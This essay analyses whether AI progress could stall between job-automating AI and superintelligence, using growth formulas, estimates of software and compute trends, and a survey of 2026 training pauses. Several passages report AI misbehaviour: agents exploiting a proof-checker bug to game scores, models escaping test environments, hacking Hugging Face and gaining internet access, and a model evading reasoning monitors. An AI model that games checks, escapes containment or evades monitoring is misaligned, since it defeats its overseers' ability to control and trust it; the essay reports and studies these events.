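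The first commenter objected that people had not found these better methods on their own, so they might not find them easily with AI that merely imitated people, and that the methods might not exist. Self-improvement could end in superintelligence or in a system that was "not smart enough to make any big improvements". For example, a simple program that evolves solutions can learn to adjust its own mutation rate, but it will never invent the methods that train modern neural networks. The commenter thought that starting an intelligence explosion might take more intelligence than automating most of the economy. The second commenter answered that automated searches had already found better network designs than human experts had.

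The doubt about reinforcement learning now looks weak, since reinforcement learning has become a large part of training. The example of the evolving program holds up better. AI has become very good at making training code faster, but in the test by Kirgis and colleagues it failed to rethink a research project that wasn't working. AI could get stuck making many small improvements and no large ones.

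Data scarcity is less of a problem where AI can produce its own data. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade, and evidence that models get worse if companies simply keep training them on their own output. But a model can use extra computing power to improve its answers, and the next model can learn from the improved answers, much as AlphaGo Zero did. Genewein and colleagues conclude that a data shortage may slow progress without blocking it, provided that companies can produce more data as their computing power grows.

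But AI can learn from improved answers only if there is a way to tell which answers are improvements. A proof checker can do that for mathematics. It may take years to find out whether a research question was a good choice, and even then people often disagree.

The same commenter also worried about a field full of money, newcomers and AI that could write passable papers. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being useful once people make it their target. If everyone used AI to produce papers that scored well, papers would no longer show which ideas were good, and real progress could become harder. Mathematicians already complain that AI companies are flooding their field with papers that people can barely follow. Such a flood would probably harm universities more than AI companies, which can test a method on their own chips instead of trusting a paper. The companies would suffer mainly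 if their internal tests became equally misleading.

### Skills that need feedback from the world

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that progress will slow once AI has learned what humans can teach it. Reed expects a company that automates AI research to produce AI that keeps improving on the company's tests but doesn't get much better at anything outside the laboratory.

The argument starts from the claim that AI becomes good at what it has practised. For most jobs, the internet contains a lot of writing about the work but no record of the work itself. A model that learns from this writing resembles a chess program that has studied commentary but never seen a game. Code is the main exception, because the work itself is text. Reed doesn't think learning more from less data would help, since for many skills there is no relevant data.

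Reed gives two reasons why a company's attempt to simulate the missing experience would fail. First, AI researchers can't judge success at a task they don't yet understand. Even in programming, Reed reports, the people who maintain the software would have rejected almost half of the solutions that an automatic grader accepted on a popular test. Second, some information does not exist until people act. Nobody can know which product customers will prefer until they can buy it, so no simulator can supply the answer. AI would have to learn such things through slow and expensive use in the real economy.

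Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, reached a similar conclusion in his talk *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), published by AI as Normal Technology. He thinks companies may achieve some kind of self-improving AI, but that this wouldn't automatically lead to humanlike AI or superintelligence. For example, clinical trials are often the slow part of developing a medicine, and they can take 10 to 15 years. Narayanan's team also found that AI agents became much more accurate over about two years, but that their reliability, the consistency employers need, rose by only five or ten percentage points.

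How fast AI can learn beyond what humans teach it depends heavily on how quickly it gets feedback. If a program takes a minute to test, an AI can get half a million results in a year, one after another, while a ten-year trial gives none in that time. Running many trials at once produces more data but doesn't make the first round finish sooner. However, people face the same delays, and AI could share the lessons of a million deployments among all its copies.

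Measurements so far suggest that AI is improving in most fields but lags in some. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that AI could complete software and reasoning tasks that take people about 100 minutes, and that this length was doubling about every four months. When AI had to operate a computer by looking at the screen, it could only complete tasks 40 to 100 times shorter. That length was growing at a similar rate, which put computer use about two years behind. Self-driving was improving more slowly, with one doubling every 20 months. At that pace, a thousandfold improvement would take almost 17 years, compared with a little over three years for software.

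METR found no field where growth was clearly slower than exponential, so these are delays rather than plateaus. But the fields researchers can measure are likely the ones where answers are easier to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds a clear acceleration from 2024, mainly in mathematics and programming, and cautions that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

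This kind of delay matters because superintelligence has to excel at *nearly every* cognitive task. AI could be far better at math than any mathematician and still judge business strategy only about as well as a good manager. If the slower skills took another ten years, that would be a stall, even with astonishing results in other fields.

Reed's argument is weaker once AI can do most jobs, because such AI must already have learned most of the skills that Reed says it can't learn in a laboratory. So the need for real-world practice would delay job-automating AI more than it would delay what comes after. Practice could still matter later, because once AI matched the best managers, it would have nobody left to copy and would have to learn from results to get far beyond them. But by then AI would be good enough for companies to use in most jobs, and each job would produce feedback. How soon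 that feedback arrived would depend on how quickly companies adopted AI, and Scott Alexander expects adoption to take years.

Narayanan also argues that people are already close to the limit of what is possible in many tasks. No AI, however intelligent, could predict the weather precisely a year ahead, because tiny errors in the starting data grow too quickly. If many tasks are like this, AI could not be far better than people at them. Results from games suggest that such limits exist but are hard to guess. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) records that programs overtook people in 1994 and reached perfect play in 2007. In chess, by contrast, a player with the highest human rating ever recorded could expect to score only about 2% of the points against the best program of 2020.

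### Can AI check its own research?

Mowshowitz's argument depends most on AI research. Gains in speed and efficiency are easy to check, and Narayanan agrees that AI might soon greatly improve its own speed and efficiency. The growth equation needs only gains of this kind, so an *r* above 1 does not require AI to be good at anything hard to check.

Improvements in a model's creativity or judgement are harder to measure. Narayanan calls creativity the "epitome of an unverifiable task", and says researchers don't understand human creativity well enough to design clear tests for it. He thinks AI is nowhere near matching the great human feats of connecting distant ideas. After his talk, OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof, which makes that claim look less secure, at least for mathematics.

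Reed sees the same difficulty with continual learning, the ability to keep learning during use. AI that learned extremely quickly on the job would not need much data in advance, so it could be deployed early and learn the rest as it worked. But AI systems trying to invent such a method would need a varied set of real problems to test which version worked best. This is a good reason to expect mistakes, but human researchers face the same difficulty. They choose between learning methods using imperfect tests, and AI has still improved a great deal.

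Genewein and colleagues consider the lack of good tests one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement. AI that optimises hard for a score tends to find the flaws in whatever produces the score. This can happen even in mathematics, where a flawed proof checker makes automatic checking unreliable. In a case study they describe, agents were proving mathematical conjectures in a simulated conference when one found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a difficult problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly among the others. Some agents reported the cheating and organised a boycott, but they had no power to stop it.

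The problem gets worse above the human level, because people can no longer compare the AI's answers with their own. AI could help by writing new tests, competing against other AI or watching for cheating, but Genewein and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to test *general* ability beyond the human level. A company might see every score rise for a year before it noticed that its models were no more useful. That could delay it by months or years, though a company with paying customers might notice sooner.

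### Reasons for and against a plateau

Genewein and colleagues still think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, "at least not when considering the intelligence of AI collectives and organizations". Their main reason is that computers have advantages that grow with computing power. A company can run an AI faster, give it more working memory and copy it along with everything it has learned. Even if each copy stayed at the human level, it seems hard to deny that millions or billions of them, each running far faster than a person, would together be superintelligent.

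Genewein and colleagues count a system as superintelligent only if it reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who have ten years to work on a single problem with the technology of 2010. They leave open how much copies of one model would gain from working together. If the copies tend to think of the same solutions, as Lambert argues, they might not meet this standard.

Genewein and colleagues' most interesting case for a plateau is what they call the abstraction barrier. Today's AI learns concepts such as force and cause from people, who worked them out over centuries through observation and experiment. They find it highly improbable that a modern model trained on just as much text, but with only the scientific knowledge from before Newton, would reason its way to general relativity. If AI can only recombine human concepts, its quick success on tests may reflect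 mastery of questions people already know how to ask, and its progress might slow when it needs new concepts.

The new proofs don't settle this, because even an extraordinary proof can rely entirely on familiar concepts. But the thought experiment sets a very demanding test. No single person from before Newton's time would have reached general relativity either. That took generations of scientists with instruments. A fairer test would give the model laboratories, many copies of itself and a long time to work.

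If AI does need to form new concepts from observation, it will have to test them with experiments, and chemical reactions and the growth of organisms can't be rushed. Genewein and colleagues say progress towards superintelligence could then be limited to the pace of experimental science. In that case, progress would be slow but wouldn't suddenly stop. They add that large groups of AIs could still far exceed human ability even if each individual AI stopped near human level.

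They don't claim to know which of these obstacles would cause a plateau of years and which would only slow progress. But they report fairly broad agreement that the current approach, even with the methods companies now add to it, isn't enough to reach human-level AI. The missing pieces include continual learning and reliable decision-making in changing situations, which many ordinary jobs require. If those turn out to be the hard part, the difficulty spike will come before AI can do most jobs, and progress from that point to superintelligence could be fairly quick.

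## How large a jump in difficulty would a stall of years need?

Mowshowitz says a long stall would need a difficulty spike of many orders of magnitude, but he doesn't say how many. The number depends on how long the stall lasts and how fast AI research goes in the meantime.

### From years to orders of magnitude

Let *D* be the distance between job-automating AI and superintelligence, in orders of magnitude of effective compute. If *D* is 6, superintelligence takes a million times as much effective compute as job-automating AI. Let *T* be the length of the stall in years, and *s* the factor by which AI researchers speed up software progress.

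Software improves about threefold a year, or 0.48 orders of magnitude, and AI researchers would raise that to 0.48*s*. The computing power in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, or 0.70 orders of magnitude. Assuming that AI researchers don't change this second rate, the passage takes *T* years only if

D = T × (0.48s + 0.70)

| Length of stall | No speed-up (s = 1) | s = 5 | s = 10 |
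| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 years | 4 | 9 | 16 |
| 5 years | 6 | 15 | 27 |
| 10 years | 12 | 31 | 55 |

(All distances are in orders of magnitude.)

If research doesn't speed up, a five-year stall requires a gap of 6 orders of magnitude, about the growth in effective compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4. A fivefold speed-up raises the required gap to 15 orders of magnitude, more than two and a half such jumps, and a tenfold speed-up raises it to 27. If research gets that fast and stays that fast, Mowshowitz's "many orders of magnitude" is a fair description.

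### How firm are the growth rates?

The growth rate of training compute is well established. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still gives fivefold a year, and Epoch AI's 90% interval is four- to sixfold. Using any other rate in that interval would change the five-year distances by less than half an order of magnitude.

But this growth may not last. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding computing power faster than the world has, and they may use a much larger share of the total within a few years. After that, their computing power could grow only about as fast as chip production. If training compute also grew 2.5-fold a year, a five-year stall would need 4 orders of magnitude with no speed-up, 14 with *s* at 5 and 26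 with *s* at 10.

Estimates of software progress differ much more. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of about three- to fourfold a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two- to sixfold.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a higher figure. Ho and colleagues used scores on 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of ability. They estimated how much extra computing raises ability from three families of Llama models, each built with one training recipe, and credited the remaining improvement to software. Their central estimate for software improvement is sixfold a year, but estimates across the three families range from no improvement to 50-fold.

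The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to train a model to a level others have already reached falls 16- to 60-fold each year. Developers who are catching up can train their models on a stronger model's answers, but the developer of the strongest model can't, so these figures are probably too high for this formula.

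The next table shows what each estimate means for a five-year stall. The last column assumes a fivefold speed-up and gives the distance in years of progress at today's pace.

| Software improves each year by | s = 1 | s = 5 | s = 10 | s = 5, in years of today's progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2-fold | 5 | 11 | 19 | 11 |
| 3-fold | 6 | 15 | 27 | 13 |
| 6-fold | 7 | 23 | 42 | 16 |
| 16-fold | 10 | 34 | 64 | 18 |
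| 60-fold | 12 | 48 | 92 | 19 |

The distance varies a lot when measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute, but much of that variation comes from the unit. If software has been improving sixfold a year rather than threefold, the gap in effective compute between GPT-2 and GPT-4 was also larger, so more orders of magnitude needn't mean a larger leap in ability. Measured in years of progress at today's rate, the distance ranges only from 11 to 19.

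On Ho and colleagues' scale, the best models gain about 0.55 points a year, of which better software alone would account for about 0.3. GPT-5 scores 1.05 points above GPT-4. If software progressed five times as fast, the best models would gain almost nine points in five years, or about eight times the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. It is hard to believe that AI able to do most jobs could improve that much without becoming superintelligent. With no speed-up, the five-year gain would be between two and three such steps, and it is much easier to believe that AI would still fall short of superintelligence after that.

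The formula also assumes that software and computing power are independent, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that most measured software progress may be a by-product of larger training runs. If nine-tenths of it were, AI researchers could speed up only the other tenth, and a five-year stall with *s* at 5 would need a jump of 7 orders of magnitude instead of 15. The true reduction is probably smaller, since people still had to invent the transformer.

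### Davidson's effective FLOP gap

Nobody has measured the distance from job-automating AI to superintelligence, but Davidson (2023) estimated an overlapping distance in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. He estimated how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do only 20% of them, weighted by economic value. He calls this the effective FLOP gap (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation) and puts it at about four orders of magnitude, with anything from one to eight plausible.

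The gap is one part of a larger simulation in which AI gradually takes over research on software and chips as effective compute grows. Simulated investment also rises sharply once AI can do about 6% of tasks, which Davidson calls "wake-up".

Davidson based his guess of four on several pieces of evidence, which he says can only weakly inform it:

| Evidence | Reasoning | Gap, in orders of magnitude |
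| --- | --- | --- |
| Limits of the AI of the time | AI with 300 times the training would still fall short of 20% of tasks, and doing all tasks might take about 10³⁶ operations | Less than 9 |
| Earlier language models | GPT-3's training run was about 300 times the size of GPT-2's, and crossing the gap might take two improvements that large | 5 |
| Brain size | A brain 10% larger goes with about 5 more IQ points, so one ten times as large might add 120 | 1 to 2 |
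| Difficulty of splitting up jobs | The tasks in a job are so entangled that AI able to take over a fifth of them may be close to doing them all | Smaller |
| Length of tasks | AI might learn 20% of tasks from examples that take seconds, but need examples that take months for the rest | More than 5 |

The brain-size evidence points to a small gap, but it relies on measuring intelligence on a single scale. In a shorter post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson explains that this could mislead because AI might be much better suited to some tasks than to others, and so might automate a fifth of tasks long before it could do the rest. Machines may already have taken over more than 80% of the cognitive tasks that people did in 1700, when most people farmed, without getting close to doing everything.

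Critics have also objected to the structure of the simulation. One looked at the code and found that the size of the gap also determines how hard the easiest tasks are. With Davidson's preferred numbers, AI that can do 20% of tasks takes 10³² operations to train, and AI that can do 5% takes about 4 × 10³⁰. If the hardest tasks turn out to be a thousand times harder than he thought, but the requirement for 20% stays the same, the simulation cuts the requirement for 5% about twelvefold, and wake-up comes about two and a half years earlier. There is no obvious reason why the difficulty of the hardest tasks should affect the easiest ones in this way.

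The same critic argues that the simulation can't represent some plausible futures, such as one where AI automates the easy tasks but runs short of good data for the others, and investors lose interest. Changing one input at a time wouldn't reveal this, because a data shortage would affect several inputs at once. Davidson acknowledges that his framework leaves out data. It also assumes that 2020 algorithms would be good enough for AGI with enough computing power, which people who think AGI needs a new breakthrough don't accept.

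His assumptions about the pace of progress now look too low. He expected effective compute to grow by an average of about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year without help from AI, but the rates in the formula add up to 1.18.

Davidson measured a different distance from the one that matters for a stall. Job-automating AI falls somewhere inside his gap, since it can do most jobs but not necessarily every cognitive task. In his simulation, AI that can do half of all tasks is about 2.3 orders of magnitude below AI that can do them all. The rest of the way to superintelligence has no estimate in orders of magnitude, but Davidson expects it to take less than a year. At a steady tenfold speed-up, a year would cover about 5.5 orders of magnitude. The total is then at most about 8, roughly half of what a five-year stall would need with a fivefold speed-up. This is a rough reconstruction, and a year could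 cover more if progress accelerates, as Davidson expects.

### How much better can software get?

Better software may never be able to cover the largest distances in the first table. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that software improvements could raise effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude before approaching effective physical limits.

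The estimate starts from the human brain, which performs roughly 10²⁴ operations while learning over a lifetime. Forethought compares this with a hypothetical "GPT-6" that takes 10²⁹ operations to train, a figure it chose before OpenAI released a model of that name. If each operation is about equally useful, the brain learns 100,000 times as efficiently, so software could improve by at least 5 orders of magnitude. Software could become even more efficient than the brain, because people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution had to build the brain from living cells. Forethought adds another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for these limitations, which gives 9 to 15 in total.

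Software would reach its ceiling of 12 orders of magnitude in about five years at five times today's pace, or two and a half years at ten times. Every distance in the first table's *s* = 10 column therefore needs more than 12 orders of magnitude from software alone, as does a ten-year stall at *s* = 5. The formula's constant speed-up can't last in those cases, because software would hit that limit first. After that, AI could improve only as fast as companies added computing power.

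A ceiling like this could cause a stall only if superintelligence needed more efficient software than the ceiling allows. That seems unlikely, because software at the ceiling would be about a trillion times as efficient as when AI first became able to do most jobs. Forethought also sees room for about a millionfold gain from better chips and a 100,000-fold gain from making more of them on Earth.

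Forethought's estimate comes from what it calls a rough research note, and the central figure of 12 depends heavily on the starting point. If job-automating AI took only 10²⁷ operations to train, it would already be a hundred times closer to the brain's efficiency, and the central estimate would fall to 10. Progress could also slow long before reaching any physical limit, because the remaining improvements might be too hard to find.

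### How much harder would each step have to be?

Mowshowitz writes about a spike in difficulty, but the length of a stall also depends on how far off superintelligence is to begin with. If it is a fair way off, a fairly small rise in difficulty can produce a long delay.

Suppose the distance is 6 orders of magnitude and AI researchers make software progress five times as fast as today. The passage then takes 1.9 years. If software improvements suddenly became harder to find, and progress slowed to a fifth of that speed, it would be back to about today's pace and the passage would take five years. The table shows how much software progress would have to slow down, for different distances, to stretch the passage to five years.

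| Distance | s = 5: time with no spike | Slowdown needed | s = 10: time with no spike | Slowdown needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1.3 years | 24-fold | 0.7 years | 47-fold |
| 6 | 1.9 years | 5-fold | 1.1 years | 10-fold |
| 10 | 3.2 years | 1.8-fold | 1.8 years | 3.7-fold |

Each of these slowdowns is smaller than two orders of magnitude. The spike in difficulty looks larger when measured in researchers, because each extra researcher adds less than the one before. If going five times as fast takes 25 times as many researchers, a fivefold slowdown means each improvement takes 25 times as much labour. On the same assumption, the 47-fold slowdown means about 2,200 times as much labour, which can fairly be called many orders of magnitude. So a stall of years would need an enormous spike if superintelligence is close, though a modest one could be enough if it is far away.

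Harder software research can delay superintelligence for only a limited time if training runs keep growing. If computing grew fivefold a year, it would cover 6 orders of magnitude in under nine years, even if software never improved again.

A longer delay would need a different kind of spike, one that increased the distance itself because additional effective compute suddenly produced much less ability. If the fivefold speed-up continued undiminished, the distance would have to grow from 6 orders of magnitude to 15 for the stall to last five years. Mowshowitz's description fits this kind of spike best, because it would have to add nine orders of magnitude.

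### How unlikely is the coincidence?

Mowshowitz also objects, in *AI 52 Oops*, that the spike would have to come "exactly at the point where the unthinkable would otherwise happen". Suppose there is one spike, equally likely to begin anywhere in a range of ten orders of magnitude that includes the threshold of job-automating AI. The chance that it begins in the order of magnitude just after the threshold is 10%. If there is only an even chance that the spike exists, this falls to 5%.

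That makes the coincidence unlikely, but not extremely so. It also assumes that the spike comes immediately after the threshold, when a stall could begin later. AI could become able to do most jobs, improve for another two orders of magnitude, and then stall. If superintelligence is 4 orders of magnitude past the threshold, a spike that begins anywhere in that range could delay it, which raises the chance from 10% to 40%. But a later spike would have to be steeper to cause the same delay, because less progress would remain for it to slow.

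The chance is also higher if there could be several spikes. If three are placed independently, there is a 27% chance that at least one begins in the first order of magnitude after the threshold. The chance rises further if a spike is more likely near the human level, for example because AI runs out of human work to learn from.

Limits on spending could also slow progress near the threshold, because building AI that can do most jobs may use up the easiest ways to spend more. Davidson notes that much recent progress came from devoting a growing share of the world's chips to training AI, which can't go on indefinitely. According to Epoch AI, investment in AI computing is already approaching $1 trillion a year. If job-automating AI arrives within a few years, training runs might therefore start to grow more slowly at about the same time. This is a good reason to doubt that the timing would be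 pure chance, but the slowdown would be mild. Cutting the growth of training compute from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year removes only 0.3 orders of magnitude a year.

*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an essay posted on an online forum, goes further and predicts that limits will appear as soon as AI reaches human knowledge, "give or take a magnitude". Its main reason is that Moore's law, the trend towards smaller transistors, is slowing down. But the point at which transistors stop shrinking is unrelated to how much people know. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has also grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so the slowdown hasn't yet had the effect the essay predicts.

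Past progress is a reason to think a spike is less likely. Effective compute grew by about 6 orders of magnitude from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and at the rates in the formula it has grown by about another 4 since then. No difficulty spike stopped progress for years over that range. A simple rule from the mathematician Laplace estimates the chance of a new kind of event from how long it has gone without happening. After 10 orders of magnitude without a spike, the rule gives about an 8% chance that one begins in the next order of magnitude, and about a 35% chance that one begins in the next 6. The rule assumes that the future will resemble the past, and people who think the human level is special reject that assumption.

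AI also doesn't reach the human level in every skill at once. It is already far ahead of people in some kinds of mathematics and behind them in using a computer screen. If each skill became harder to improve around the human level, the slowdowns would come at different times, so overall progress would slow gradually. Progress could also speed up suddenly. Davidson gives about a 6% chance that AI will make more than ten years' worth of progress in one jump somewhere around the human range.

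### Which stalls does the objection rule out?

Mowshowitz's objection works against someone who believes that AI will make research five or ten times as fast, that this speed-up will last, and that superintelligence will still take many years. That person has to believe that such AI is still an enormous distance from superintelligence, and at a tenfold speed-up the distance may be more than better software could ever cover. If the distance is smaller, a spike in difficulty has to cancel the speed-up at just the right time.

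But many people who expect a slow passage don't believe the speed-up will last. They may think it will start small, because researchers have to wait for chips and experiments, or that it will fade as ideas get harder to find. Suppose software improves at 5 times today's pace in the first year (*s* = 5) and *s* then halves every year, falling below a third by the fifth. Effective compute would grow by 8 orders of magnitude in five years, compared with 15 if the speed-up lasted. If training compute also grew only 2.5-fold a year, the total would be 6.6 orders of magnitude, slightly more than the growth from GPT-2 to GPT-4. A gap of that size between job-automating AI and superintelligence would be enough for the passage to take five years, without a spike in difficulty at any point.

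Mowshowitz was answering Sully, who predicted a long gap without saying what would cause it. Mowshowitz's objection is a fair challenge to Sully, whose prediction would need either a very large distance or some reason for the speed-up to be weak. Someone who already has such a reason doesn't need a coincidence, and Mowshowitz would have to show that the reason is wrong.

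## Could human decisions or outside shocks cause the delay?

Even if AI research was going quickly, people could stop it or lose the money and chips it depends on. Mowshowitz's point about coincidence doesn't apply to a deliberate stop, because people are most likely to stop AI when it becomes powerful enough to frighten them. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their work in 2026, when AI could not yet do most jobs.

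### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services. OpenAI then partially paused training, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI gave details on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller runs continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, after putting new security requirements in place, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

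The attack was only one reason for the delay. On August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its unreleased model, Astra. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own safety rules required it to slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards. By September 1, less than four weeks later, OpenAI had concluded that Astra reached the critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

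TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that in the next incident, on September 20, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that training resumed on October 1.

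OpenAI also shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September because it "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). The company was unhappy with how well the model stayed within its instructions and how it reported on its own work. It released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on November 17.

Anthropic put off pretraining new frontier models for six weeks. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that it decided this independently of any security incidents. In an August 31 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic had also said it was suspending its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

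| Company | What it held back | For how long |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days, until October 1 |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | For good, but its successor came out nearly two months later |
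| Anthropic | Riskier reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of new frontier models | Six weeks |

These delays are short compared with a stall of years. OpenAI's two training pauses add up to 25 days, or about a sixth of the five months from July to November. If the company kept losing a sixth of its time, a two-year passage to superintelligence would take about 2.4 years. That may be an overestimate, since the first pause covered only some of OpenAI's training. But some work stayed on hold after the pauses, and OpenAI says meeting its new standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

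The new safeguards also use computing power. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing its models use when they run under supervision. If every use of its chips required 20% more computing, the company would lose about six weeks of growth in training compute, at the recent rate of fivefold a year. This would be a one-time loss unless monitoring came to require even more computing.

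### Could a safety pause last for years?

The pauses were short partly because OpenAI knew what to fix. After the September incident, it had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI patched, and it cut the training systems off from the internet. AI that could do most jobs could presumably do this kind of security work too, making such pauses shorter.

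A pause would last much longer if nobody knew how to solve the problem behind it. OpenAI relies heavily on monitoring its models' written reasoning, and this may be getting harder. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra evades such monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. If that trend continued, a company might eventually have a model that it could neither trust nor monitor, which no patch would fix.

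Outside reviewers might also find problems the company had missed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

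According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), people inside OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing whether to keep future models inside the laboratories or stop training more advanced ones. The article reports that staff said in November that their unreleased models were better than any released system at mathematics, science and AI research, but harder to control. Neither company had announced either step for its whole next generation of models.

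A company that kept a model to itself would earn less from it, but could still use it to develop the next one. The public might see no progress for years while AI research continued at full speed. Unlike withholding a model, pausing training would directly delay superintelligence, so the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence of restraint than the pauses in training.

All of these events also happened before AI could automate most jobs. A pause now delays both job-automating AI and superintelligence, so it may not change the gap between them. The pauses still show that companies will stop work for safety reasons, at least for a few weeks.

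### Calls for a slower pace

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. He hoped this would gain the world "an extra year or two". Even if everyone did as he asked, that would be less than a stall of several years, but it could extend the time between AI that can automate most jobs and superintelligence from three years to five.

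OpenAI has since made a proposal that could cause a much longer delay. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called on November 30 for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each limit. Altman and Brockman write that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control of the future. If the first limit were close to the human level and adequate safeguards took ten years to develop, the result would be an intentional ten-year stall.

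The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. The suggested measurement is also weak. OpenAI wants to rely partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore use reinforcement learning to make its models much more capable without seeming to approach the limit. Outsiders also can't verify the scores OpenAI has published, because they come from internal code.

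Companies have also been reluctant to bind themselves to a pause. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic's later delay of six weeks shows it will still slow down voluntarily. But a promise to pause only when it has a significant lead would probably not last through years of close competition.

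President Trump has so far opposed slowing AI development. In late September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and vowed never to "stifle" AI. He signed an accord with six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors, but it has no legal force. After his summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI, and the US announced a channel for reporting AI incidents. The talks could produce an agreement on the pace of AI development, but the reporting channel doesn't limit research.

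### Does automation bring money or restraint?

Mowshowitz's second premise is that AI able to do most jobs would bring a rush of money and competition. The money is already coming in. Chan and colleagues note that AI companies are deploying more capital, as a share of US output, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. Four months of incidents and delays have evidently not scared investors away. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, though it has postponed its stock market listing until next year. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only days before Anthropic's listing.

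AI that could do most jobs would be far more valuable than these systems. Its owner could sell work equivalent to that of millions of employees, and rivals without it would risk losing their customers. Governments also have reasons to compete. In People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, Altman and Brockman say governments increasingly see advanced AI as important to national security and economic competitiveness. Chan and colleagues write that a country might use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one.

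The same abilities would also give people reasons to slow AI down. The most obvious is unemployment, since most voters have jobs that such AI could do. Another is fear of losing control, which has already had some effect. Rep. Lieu's office has published an article describing a proposed AI Kill Switch Act and calls from US lawmakers for new measures after the recent security incidents. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its safety requirements slow its releases.

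Investment may take effect before political opposition does, though. Investors can react to AI's abilities as soon as they see them, and companies can put AI researchers to work at once. Mass unemployment would come only after employers had adopted AI, which Scott Alexander expects to take years. Superintelligence might arrive before enough people had lost their jobs to change an election. Security incidents can produce a much quicker reaction, because a single attack can alarm people before AI has spread through the economy.

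Competition also makes pausing harder, because a company that stops training can fall behind its rivals. OpenAI says its September pause hurt its competitive position, and that it had to decide without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. It cites this as a reason for common rules. A cautious company therefore has a reason to support regulation, but until regulation exists it also has a reason to resume training quickly.

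Events in 2026 support the second premise so far, since investment continued and the pauses lasted weeks. But Mowshowitz describes only one side of the reaction. If AI that could do most jobs caused an incident much worse than the Hugging Face attack, the political response might outweigh the commercial one.

### Crashes, wars and protests

Investors could lose confidence in AI companies, perhaps because revenue grew more slowly than debts. Such a loss of confidence can last for years. After the internet bubble peaked in March 2000, the Nasdaq index of technology shares took 15 years to recover, even though internet use kept growing.

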